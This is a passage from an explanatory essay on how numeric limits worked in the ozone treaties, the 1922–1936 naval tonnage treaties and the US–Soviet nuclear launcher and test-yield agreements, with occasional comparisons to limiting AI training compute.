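Ozone-depleting potential measures only damage to ozone, but CFCs and many of the gases that replaced them are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy much less ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The table compares three common refrigerants. Global warming potential is the warming that a gas causes over a century relative to the same mass of CO₂.

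| Gas | Ozone-depleting potential | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Replacing a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HFC-134a eliminated that tonne's contribution to a country's ozone total and cut its warming effect by 87 percent. But the treaty did not yet limit HFCs, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because they were replacing the older gases, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

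The parties agreed to limit HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, after seven years of negotiation. Developed countries must cut them by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. This time the parties weighted the gases by how much warming they cause. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the following year. Because the limits came through an amendment, each country had to ratify them separately. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 22 of the 198 parties had not done so by mid-November 2026.

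The treaty also leaves out some gases that harm ozone. According to NOAA, chlorine in the lower atmosphere from the controlled gases fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020, while chlorine from short-lived gases outside the treaty rose by about 2 parts per trillion a year. That rise offset about a seventh of the decline.

A larger gap concerns feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories convert into other products. The treaty does not count ozone-depleting gases made for this purpose, because negotiators expected almost none to escape. Feedstock use is nearly the only reason anyone still makes these gases, says Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at MIT, in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026). Reimann and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.6 percent of production leaks out, compared with the 0.5 percent that their reference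 case assumed. If leaks continue at this rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years late. Part of the increase in leaks comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs and HCFCs, according to Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*.

### Smuggling and the hidden CFC-11

In the 1990s, some companies cheated by labelling newly made CFCs as recycled and smuggling them into the United States and Europe, because recycled gas did not count towards a country's consumption.

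The most serious known violation came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, a rise of 25 percent. Old foam and appliances still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking. Somebody was apparently making the gas, although countries were reporting almost no production.

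The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise.

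The hidden emissions equalled only about 1 percent of the CFCs the world made in 1986, so they did not undo the progress made under the treaty. But national reports alone would not have exposed them. Scientists could trace them because the gas stays in the air for decades and monitoring stations happened to be downwind. NOAA warned in 2022 that the monitoring network still had too many gaps to establish whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

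Measurements also show far more HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, than countries report, and the gap remains unexplained. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties at the November 2026 meeting encouraged one another to share HFC-23 data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

### The ozone layer's recovery

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 averaged over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. The amount of ozone-depleting gas over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Outside the Antarctic, the evidence that total ozone has begun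 to recover is still weak.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year shows very little about long-term recovery. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributed it to unusually strong winds around Antarctica and reported that recovery was still on track. If the treaty had judged countries each year by the size of the hole, they would have done well in 2025 and badly in 2026 because of that year's winds.

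### How much credit the numbers deserve

Economists have questioned whether the first limits changed much. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that, before the treaty's first cuts took effect, many countries had already reduced their CFC emissions by more than it required. They argued that the treaty largely formalized cuts these countries wanted to make anyway. The United States had its own reasons to make cuts, since its government estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths.

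This argument is strongest for the late 1980s and for rich countries. It is weaker for the complete phase-out, which required substitutes that companies weren't yet selling in 1987. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked too expensive to sell. It resumed the work in 1986, with a treaty in prospect. Cheap substitutes therefore help explain why the limits worked, but companies developed those substitutes partly because they faced or expected limits. With a dated schedule, companies could estimate roughly how large the market for replacements would be and when it would open.

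The same treaty worked less well where substitutes were poor. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for certain uses. Many American strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good way to clear their soil of pests, and the parties let the United States use about 37 percent of its baseline amount that year. Such exemptions continued for more than a decade. The procedure and trade rules were the same as for CFCs, so the difference suggests that a numeric limit can speed up a feasible change much more easily than it can force a painful one.

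The treaty used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties, and later stopped selling to them and restricted trade in products such as refrigerators. Once most large markets had joined, a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Barrett considers the restrictions essential because they made joining worthwhile for each country as long as enough others had joined. The production limits made the threat of restrictions practical by defining what a party had to do, but the limits would have had much less force without that threat. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) also credits citizens and business leaders who acted alongside the treaty.

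Because only a few companies produced CFCs, production was easy to count, and the companies that lost the CFC market could sell its replacement. AI has only the first advantage. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments could count the chips and restrict trade in them, but a developer that had to stop training larger models would have no equally profitable substitute to sell. Computing would also be a less stable unit than tonnes of CFCs. A tonne of CFC-12 does about as much damage now as it did in 1987, but developers can do more with the same amount of computing every year.

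## Tonnage limits on warships, 1922 to 1936

Governments could give up CFCs because industry found substitutes. Warships are harder to limit because governments keep them for use against one another, but between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers limited their fleets by treaty, with the limits set in tons.

On 12 November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap or stop building. All three countries were worried about money. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) notes that the navy was the largest single expense in both the Japanese and American budgets. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that the British economy shrank by 9.7 percent that year. In February 1922 the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with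 France and Italy.

### What the treaty limited

The treaty gave each country a total for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time) and another for aircraft carriers. These are the figures in the text that *Foreign Relations of the United States* printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
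|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years.

Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns of more than 8 inches, but the treaty set no total for them, so a navy could have as many submarines, destroyers and cruisers as its government would pay for. (Cruisers were fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping.) Hughes had wanted totals for these ships too. Britain asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers to guard its empire and offered the United States 300,000 and Japan 250,000, but neither would accept. The negotiators settled for a limit on each ship,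 and chose those figures partly because they let Britain keep the large Hawkins-class cruisers it was already building.

### Ships and money saved

The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, by Maurer and Maurer's count. *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), by the arms control historian Michael Krepon, puts the tonnage at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The total, almost 1.8 million tons, was more than the 1.37 million that the treaty allowed the three countries to keep. Some of these ships were old and some existed only on paper, but others were already under construction.

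Finance ministers also cut defence budgets over the next few years, as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The US Navy's spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923, though some of that fall would have happened without a treaty because the navy was still shrinking after the First World War. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) argues that the treaty followed cuts that politicians already favoured. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to plan their budgets as if there would be no great war for ten years.

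But a country that wanted to save money could not safely stop building alone. A naval writer recalled in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) that the British Admiralty could not afford to continue the race, "nor could it afford to stop if others went on". Agreed totals solved that problem. They also worked because Hughes chose an obvious place to stop. American admirals had wanted 820,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, but Hughes's team proposed that everyone halt roughly where they were, a plan that *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* calls "stop now". Any figure other than existing strength would have required an argument about what each country deserved.

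### Cruisers at exactly 10,000 tons

The cruiser limit was well above the size of most cruisers then in service. Britain's wartime light cruisers were mostly between 4,000 and 5,000 tons, and the newest American ones were about 7,000. After 1922 all five navies started building much bigger ships with 8-inch guns, which became known as treaty cruisers.

| | 8-inch cruisers built under the treaties | Of these, designed for about 10,000 tons |
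|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 18 |
| British Empire | 15 | 13 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 |
| France | 7 | 7 |
| Italy | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **59** | **53** |

This is the clearest recorded case of the permission effect. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, American officers felt they had to have these cruisers because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed" and because other navies had them. The writer doubted that the cruisers were worth the money, since they were slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to hunt and too thinly armoured to survive a meeting with battleships. The writer thought the negotiators had no idea that by limiting certain features they were forcing a new type of ship on every navy.

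Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Britain's Hawkins class, begun during the war, already came close to 10,000 tons, and the US Navy wanted large cruisers that could cross the Pacific without refuelling. Japan was planning cruisers with 8-inch guns before the conference met. The limit also held sizes down. The United States laid down cruisers of about 14,000 tons in 1941, once the treaties no longer applied.

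A general trend towards bigger cruisers does not explain why 53 ships were the same size, though, because the five navies had very different needs. According to the 1931 article, Britain could manage with cruisers of 6,500 tons because it had refuelling bases all over the world, while the United States needed at least 9,000. Without the limit, the navies would probably have built a range of sizes. Britain did build two smaller cruisers with 8-inch guns in the late 1920s, at a little over 8,000 tons each, because it wanted more cruisers for its money.

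The navy needed funding as well as permission to build ships. In the mid-1920s, Dingman notes, Congress authorised eight of the large cruisers but at first funded only two. But a limit can slowly become a target. Naval officers spoke of "treaty strength" as the size the fleet ought to be, and in 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to it. Even then, according to Krepon, American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942.

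### The race in ships without totals

After the treaty froze battleship building, countries competed in the types of ship whose total tonnage it did not limit. Over the next few years, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Krepon calls the ten-year holiday in battleship building "a fiction" because the treaty "re-channeled" the race into heavy cruisers and submarines.

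The three powers met in Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships but failed to agree. Britain wanted 70 cruisers and a limit on their size, while the Americans preferred large ones. Equal total tonnage would not have settled this, because a navy with 300,000 tons could build 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 46 of 6,500, and each side thought the other would gain an advantage from its choice.

They tried again in London in 1930, when the Depression had made every treasury keener to save. This time the three agreed on totals for all the remaining main classes:

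| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| **Total tons** | **526,200** | **541,700** | **367,050** | **69.75%** |

The London treaty also closed a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier. The Washington treaty had counted only carriers of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting toward the country's carrier tonnage limit. The new definition, in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (reproduced by NavWeaps), covered any carrier "whatever its displacement". Japan had already started building the *Ryūjō* by then, so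 it was left with a cramped, unstable ship that counted toward the limit.

Navies soon exploited gaps in the limits. They could build only a fixed number of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so they built 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns. The 1931 article had predicted that these might be just as dangerous, since a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast. The London treaty also exempted surface ships of 600 tons or less. Japan built torpedo boats just under that size and gave them about half a destroyer's armament. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

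France and Italy never accepted the new totals. Their refusal worried Britain, which had to think about the Mediterranean as well as the Pacific, so the London treaty let its parties exceed their limits if new warships built by a country outside the limits threatened them.

### Designing to the definition

A ship's weight depends on what is on board, so the negotiators in Washington had to specify what counted. They defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, food and stores, ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. (The tons were British ones of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms.)

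Standard displacement left out fuel for a good reason. An American cruiser had to cross the Pacific, while an Italian one rarely left the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, the American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. But no ship was ever at its standard displacement at sea, as Naval Gazing (2018) remarks. The American cruiser *Pensacola* had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons but weighed about 11,500 fully loaded, 27 percent more.

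Tonnage was a proxy for fighting power, and once the treaties limited it, navies worked to get more fighting power out of each ton. Designers switched to welding and lighter metals, and they gave the first treaty cruisers very little armour to preserve their guns and speed. Ships could therefore become far more powerful without adding to the tonnage counted under the treaties. Chip designers later tailored their products to the wording of American export controls in much the same way.

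Legal interpretation also weakened the limits. The treaty let countries convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. A separate clause let them add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines when they rebuilt existing ships. The United States applied both rules to the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which it was converting from battlecruisers. It listed each at 33,000 tons, with a note that this excluded the extra allowance, although each came to about 36,000. The United States did this openly and arguably legally, but it used a clause about improving old ships to raise the limit on new ones.

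### Ships that weighed more than their governments declared

Italy reported false weights. It declared the cruiser *Gorizia* at the 10,000-ton limit, but the ship's standard displacement was about 11,700 tons, 17 percent over. In 1936 an explosion forced the *Gorizia* into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where staff worked out that it was too heavy. Britain does not seem to have protested publicly.

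Naval Gazing considers Japan's Mogami class probably the worst offender. Japan gave these cruisers fifteen guns each and declared them at 8,500 tons, which let it fit more of them into its London total. The finished ships displaced more than 11,000 tons. Even at that weight, the first ones were so top-heavy and weakly built that the navy had to reconstruct them.

Neither treaty provided for inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection agency. Governments relied on their naval attachés, who could easily count battleships. A 19FortyFive commentary attributes much of the treaty's success to battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide". An observer on shore cannot weigh a ship, so the limits on total numbers were much easier to check than the limits on size.

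The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. The *Gorizia* is a counterexample, but it does not undermine the study's broader finding that countries mostly kept the arms agreements of the period that they had negotiated freely and broke those that victors had imposed, whether or not there were inspectors. The overweight cruisers did breach the treaties, but a few thousand hidden tons did not decide the balance between fleets of several hundred thousand tons.

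### How the ratio became a grievance

The tonnage limits for American, British and Japanese capital ships were in the ratio 5:5:3, so Japan was allowed 60 percent of the American tonnage. Japanese naval planners wanted 70 percent because they believed an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times as strong at 60 percent.

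This calculation treated a rule of thumb as far more precise than it was. It left out the quality of the ships, the weather, how many ships the Americans would keep in the Atlantic, and how well each side fought. For capital ships, the ten percentage points came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

The head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent because he thought Japan would lose a building race with the United States. In return, the three powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which would make it much harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan. American code-breakers also helped, because they were reading the delegation's cables and could confirm what Tokyo would settle for.

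Another Japanese admiral, Katō Kanji, never accepted the figure and spent the next decade organising officers around the demand for 70 percent. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the growing opposition within the naval staff, and *Return to great power competition* describes how supporters and opponents of the treaty carried on the same dispute through friendly journalists.

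In London in 1930 Japan asked for 70 percent of the American total in the newly limited ships and got 69.75 percent. But its share of heavy cruisers, which both navies thought essential in a battle, was only about 60 percent. The Americans tried to soften this by promising to build slowly, so that Japan's share would be 72 percent in 1935 and fall later. Katō Kanji wanted a full 70 percent in cruisers, and a fierce political fight followed. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi won it with the emperor's help. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of the wound.

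By then the ratio, "once benign", had become a serious obstacle, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study. American officers treated it as the natural way to measure sea power, while many Japanese saw it as a statement that their country ranked below the Anglo-Saxon powers. The clarity of 5:5:3 had made it easy to agree on, but also easy to resent, because people who knew nothing about naval guns could understand that three was less than five.

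A ratio is also harder to revise than the ozone treaty's limits. The ozone parties could all tighten their limits together, and scientific findings gave them a reason to. Japan could raise its ratio only if the United States and Britain accepted a smaller advantage, and no scientific finding could have settled whether Japan should have 60 or 70 percent of their tonnage. The Washington treaty required a conference after about eight years to consider technical developments, but any change needed every party's agreement.

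By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", the same total for all three navies. The United States and Britain would not agree, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty. The two countries still refused equal totals at a second London conference, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

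The United States, Britain and France signed a last treaty in 1936, which dropped the limits on total tonnage and limited only individual ships. In response to the treaty cruisers, it barred new cruisers of more than 8,000 tons and new capital ships of less than 17,500 until 1943, according to the National Library of New Zealand's copy of the text, so that navies could not build ships between those sizes. Japan was not bound by the treaty, and in 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The three signatories raised their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons the following year.

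### Whether the limits slowed the race or only moved it

According to Dingman, historians now broadly agree that the treaties improved relations and cut defence spending while conditions were favourable, but did not end naval competition. They disagree about how much that competition mattered. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) reports John Jordan's argument in *Warships After Washington* that the treaty achieved its limited aims, and that people call it a failure mainly because the Second World War happened.

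Judging by tonnage, Krepon's "re-channeled" seems only partly right. The 59 treaty cruisers totaled a little under 600,000 tons. Even if the treaty caused all of them to be built, that is only a third of the capital-ship tonnage that three of the five navies gave up. The comparison is rough, because a ton of new cruiser cost more than a ton of old battleship was worth, and the navies also built other ships. But the limits clearly stopped an expensive battleship race for about a decade, and not all of it reappeared elsewhere.

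Aircraft later made the battleship totals much less important. The treaty also limited carriers, but it encouraged navies to build them by allowing the conversion of battlecruiser hulls that would otherwise have been scrapped. One of these conversions, Japan's *Akagi*, took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, where the main targets were battleships that the treaty had regulated. The treaty system had already collapsed in 1936 because of disputes over status and empire, not obsolescence, and most admirals at the time still thought that battleships would decide a war.

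The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared. This argument also appears in AI policy. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns the United States against enforceable limits on its AI companies, which it thinks would let rivals catch up, and cites the Washington treaty as an example of where such talks can lead. The naval record only weakly supports this argument. For most of the period, the US Navy was smaller than the treaties allowed because Congress would not pay for more ships. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study argues that, given this reluctance, Japan might have pulled much further ahead if the treaties had not limited Japanese shipbuilding too.

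## Ceilings on nuclear missiles and tests

Italy and Japan got away with understating the tonnage of their cruisers because nobody on shore could weigh a ship. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. Both sides could still add warheads without lying about their launchers. The number of launchers hardly changed for the rest of the decade, while the number of warheads nearly doubled.

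### More warheads on the same launchers

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze launchers for five years at these levels, which come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
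| Silos for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes | 656 | 740 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | **2,358** |

Either country could add submarine missile tubes, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

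The United States accepted the smaller total partly because it had about three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement left out. It was also fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. Satellites can photograph a silo, but the images don't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) state that the country "had no ongoing program but MIRV" and did not intend to build more land-based missiles. The freeze therefore didn't stop anything the United States planned to do in the next five years.

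By the late 1970s the United States still had 1,710 launchers. It had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, and the other 664 missiles could each hit one target. Together they could hit about 7,300 separate targets (1,650 + 4,960 + 664). The US Defense Department, which also counted weapons carried by bombers, estimated that the United States had about 5,700 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500 in 1972, and that they had about 9,200 and 6,000 at the start of 1980. The average launcher could by then hit several times as many targets as when the negotiators chose launchers as the unit to limit, much as a given amount of training compute now produces a more capable model than it used to.

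MIRVs also made the balance less stable. When every missile had one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for each silo it destroyed. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos with two warheads each, so the side that fires first gains more. The Soviet Union had 308 very large missiles that could eventually carry ten warheads each, or nearly three warheads for every American silo.

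The two countries disagreed about who was to blame. The briefing notes say that the United States tried to limit MIRV testing and deployment and that Soviet counterproposals in effect rejected those limits. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, puts more of the blame on Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who sided with the Pentagon against State Department officials who wanted a ban. Nixon and Kissinger expected MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have its own.

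Brezhnev later assured Kissinger that the Soviet Union was keeping the agreement. "We have developed a MIRV but that is all that is taking place," he said, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the US Office of the Historian. The agreement's text, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), did allow improvements. It also barred either side from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators never agreed on how big a heavy missile was. The Soviet Union replaced one light missile with another that could carry roughly three times the payload.

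The official American account, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), describes the freeze as a "holding action" to buy time for further talks. By that standard it did some good. Soviet missile numbers had been rising throughout the negotiations, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and the freeze stopped the building of new silos. But both countries deployed MIRVs during that time.

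### The Vladivostok ceilings

The unequal totals angered many American senators, and Congress asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits. When President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974, they still had to settle how many launchers and MIRVs to allow and whether the two countries should have the same limits, according to Ford's account in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. They agreed on the same ceiling for each country, 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* sets out.

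Critics said that these ceilings ratified growth that both countries had already planned. American plans at the time support this. They included 550 land-based and 496 submarine missiles with MIRVs, plus 240 more for ten planned Trident submarines, for a total of 1,286, just under the limit of 1,320. The Soviet Union had hardly any MIRVed missiles in service in 1974. By 1979 it had 752, still within the limit. The limit also did not restrict how many warheads each missile could carry.

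The article *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* conceded that the deal put "no substantial controls on existing or planned strategic weapons systems" but considered it a turning point. Equal ceilings disposed of several disputes that had blocked the talks. Soviet negotiators had wanted compensation for British and French submarines, for American aircraft based in Europe and for their country's geography, while the Americans had worried about the heavier payloads of Soviet missiles. On this view, the two sides had to agree on an equal starting point before discussing cuts, because otherwise every proposed cut would reopen the argument about who was ahead.

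The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the 2,400 ceiling and lowered it to 2,250 from January 1981, according to the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but in 1985 the United States dismantled a missile submarine to stay within one of its limits when a new one went to sea. It probably would not have done so that year without the limit. In late 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the 1,320 limit, which by then also covered bombers with cruise missiles.

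Large cuts in long-range weapons came only with the START treaty of 1991, though, and they owed at least as much to Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy as to the ceilings. The two countries also agreed in 1987, without an equal ceiling to start from, to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads and the United States gave up 856, by the count in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Zero was an equal limit that didn't require anyone to decide what the existing forces were worth. Inspectors still found irregularities, such as missiles parked just outside the boundary of an elimination site, but even one missile in the wrong place was easy to recognise as a problem.

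### A limit that nobody could measure exactly

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It barred underground nuclear weapons tests of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is about the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining inside the American government. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Kissinger learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, so he raised the offer. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons plans.

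The treaty did not take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to finish their larger tests. The United States used that time to test warheads for its next generation of missiles and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

To estimate the yield of a Soviet test, American seismologists measured the waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union and used a formula based on explosions of known size:

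magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + bias

A and B came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and carries seismic waves well, so the same explosion looks bigger there. The bias term corrects for this difference. American scientists had known since the 1960s that they needed such a correction, because the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

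In 1977 the scientists advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests. If the right correction is 0.35, B is 0.75 and analysts apply half the correction, the remaining error of 0.175 multiplies the estimated yield by 10 to the power 0.175 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of nearly 260 kilotons.

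Even with the right correction, yield estimates would have scattered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes this scatter with an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half the true yield and double it.

| How seismologists measure the test | Uncertainty factor | Range for a 150-kiloton test |
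|---|---|---|
| One type of seismic wave | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Several types combined | about 1.5 | 100–225 kt |
| Several types, after calibrating the site | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |

Combining methods reduces random error because the errors partly cancel. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2 to the power 1/√*n*, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Calibration, which means setting off explosions of known yield at the site, removes most of the bias. Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange calibration data once both had ratified it, but the Senate hesitated to approve ratification partly because it doubted the measurements.

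From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, with 95 percent probability, have been as large as 300. This misread the statistics. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less, and that three such tests in a row had about one chance in 64,000 of all registering that low. A country that cheated also couldn't control the direction of the random error, and a 300-kiloton test was as likely to register above 600 kilotons as below 150.

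A country that obeyed the limit, however, was almost certain to have some tests measured above it. If it carried out twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons and its rival measured them with an uncertainty factor of 2, there would be a 92 percent chance of at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected if every test had been legal, and the office judged the pattern consistent with compliance. One analysis of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 gave an average yield of 150 kilotons.

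Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on testing in 1987, recalls that six government agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. President Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviet Union of a probable violation. President Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after American scientists measured a Soviet test on site in 1988. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a way to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but Hafemeister, who took part in the process, also thought it was politicised.

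American scientists used the same on-site method on an American test in 1988 and measured 155 to 163 kilotons, according to the *Washington Post*. Soviet seismologists estimated the yield at 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and it probably did.

Everyone involved knew that the 150-kiloton limit was a negotiated figure, so the limit itself did no harm. Problems arose when people treated estimates of a test's yield as if they were as exact as the limit. The two governments partly foresaw this and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. But they had no shared rule for when an estimate was high enough to prove a breach. The Office of Technology Assessment compared an estimate of 160 kilotons to driving at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and thought that an estimate of 180 to 190 would justify concluding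 that a violation had probably occurred. Outsiders who try to infer a developer's training compute would need a similar margin, since their errors can be at least as large.

The limit ended the largest tests. Before 1974, the Soviet Union had probably tested at up to 3,000 kilotons underground. But the limit did not reduce the number of tests, and the two countries carried out about 500 more before they ratified the treaty in 1990. By then, more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads, and weapons designers had become better at predicting high yields from smaller tests, so the limit mattered less to both sides.

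### From launchers to warheads

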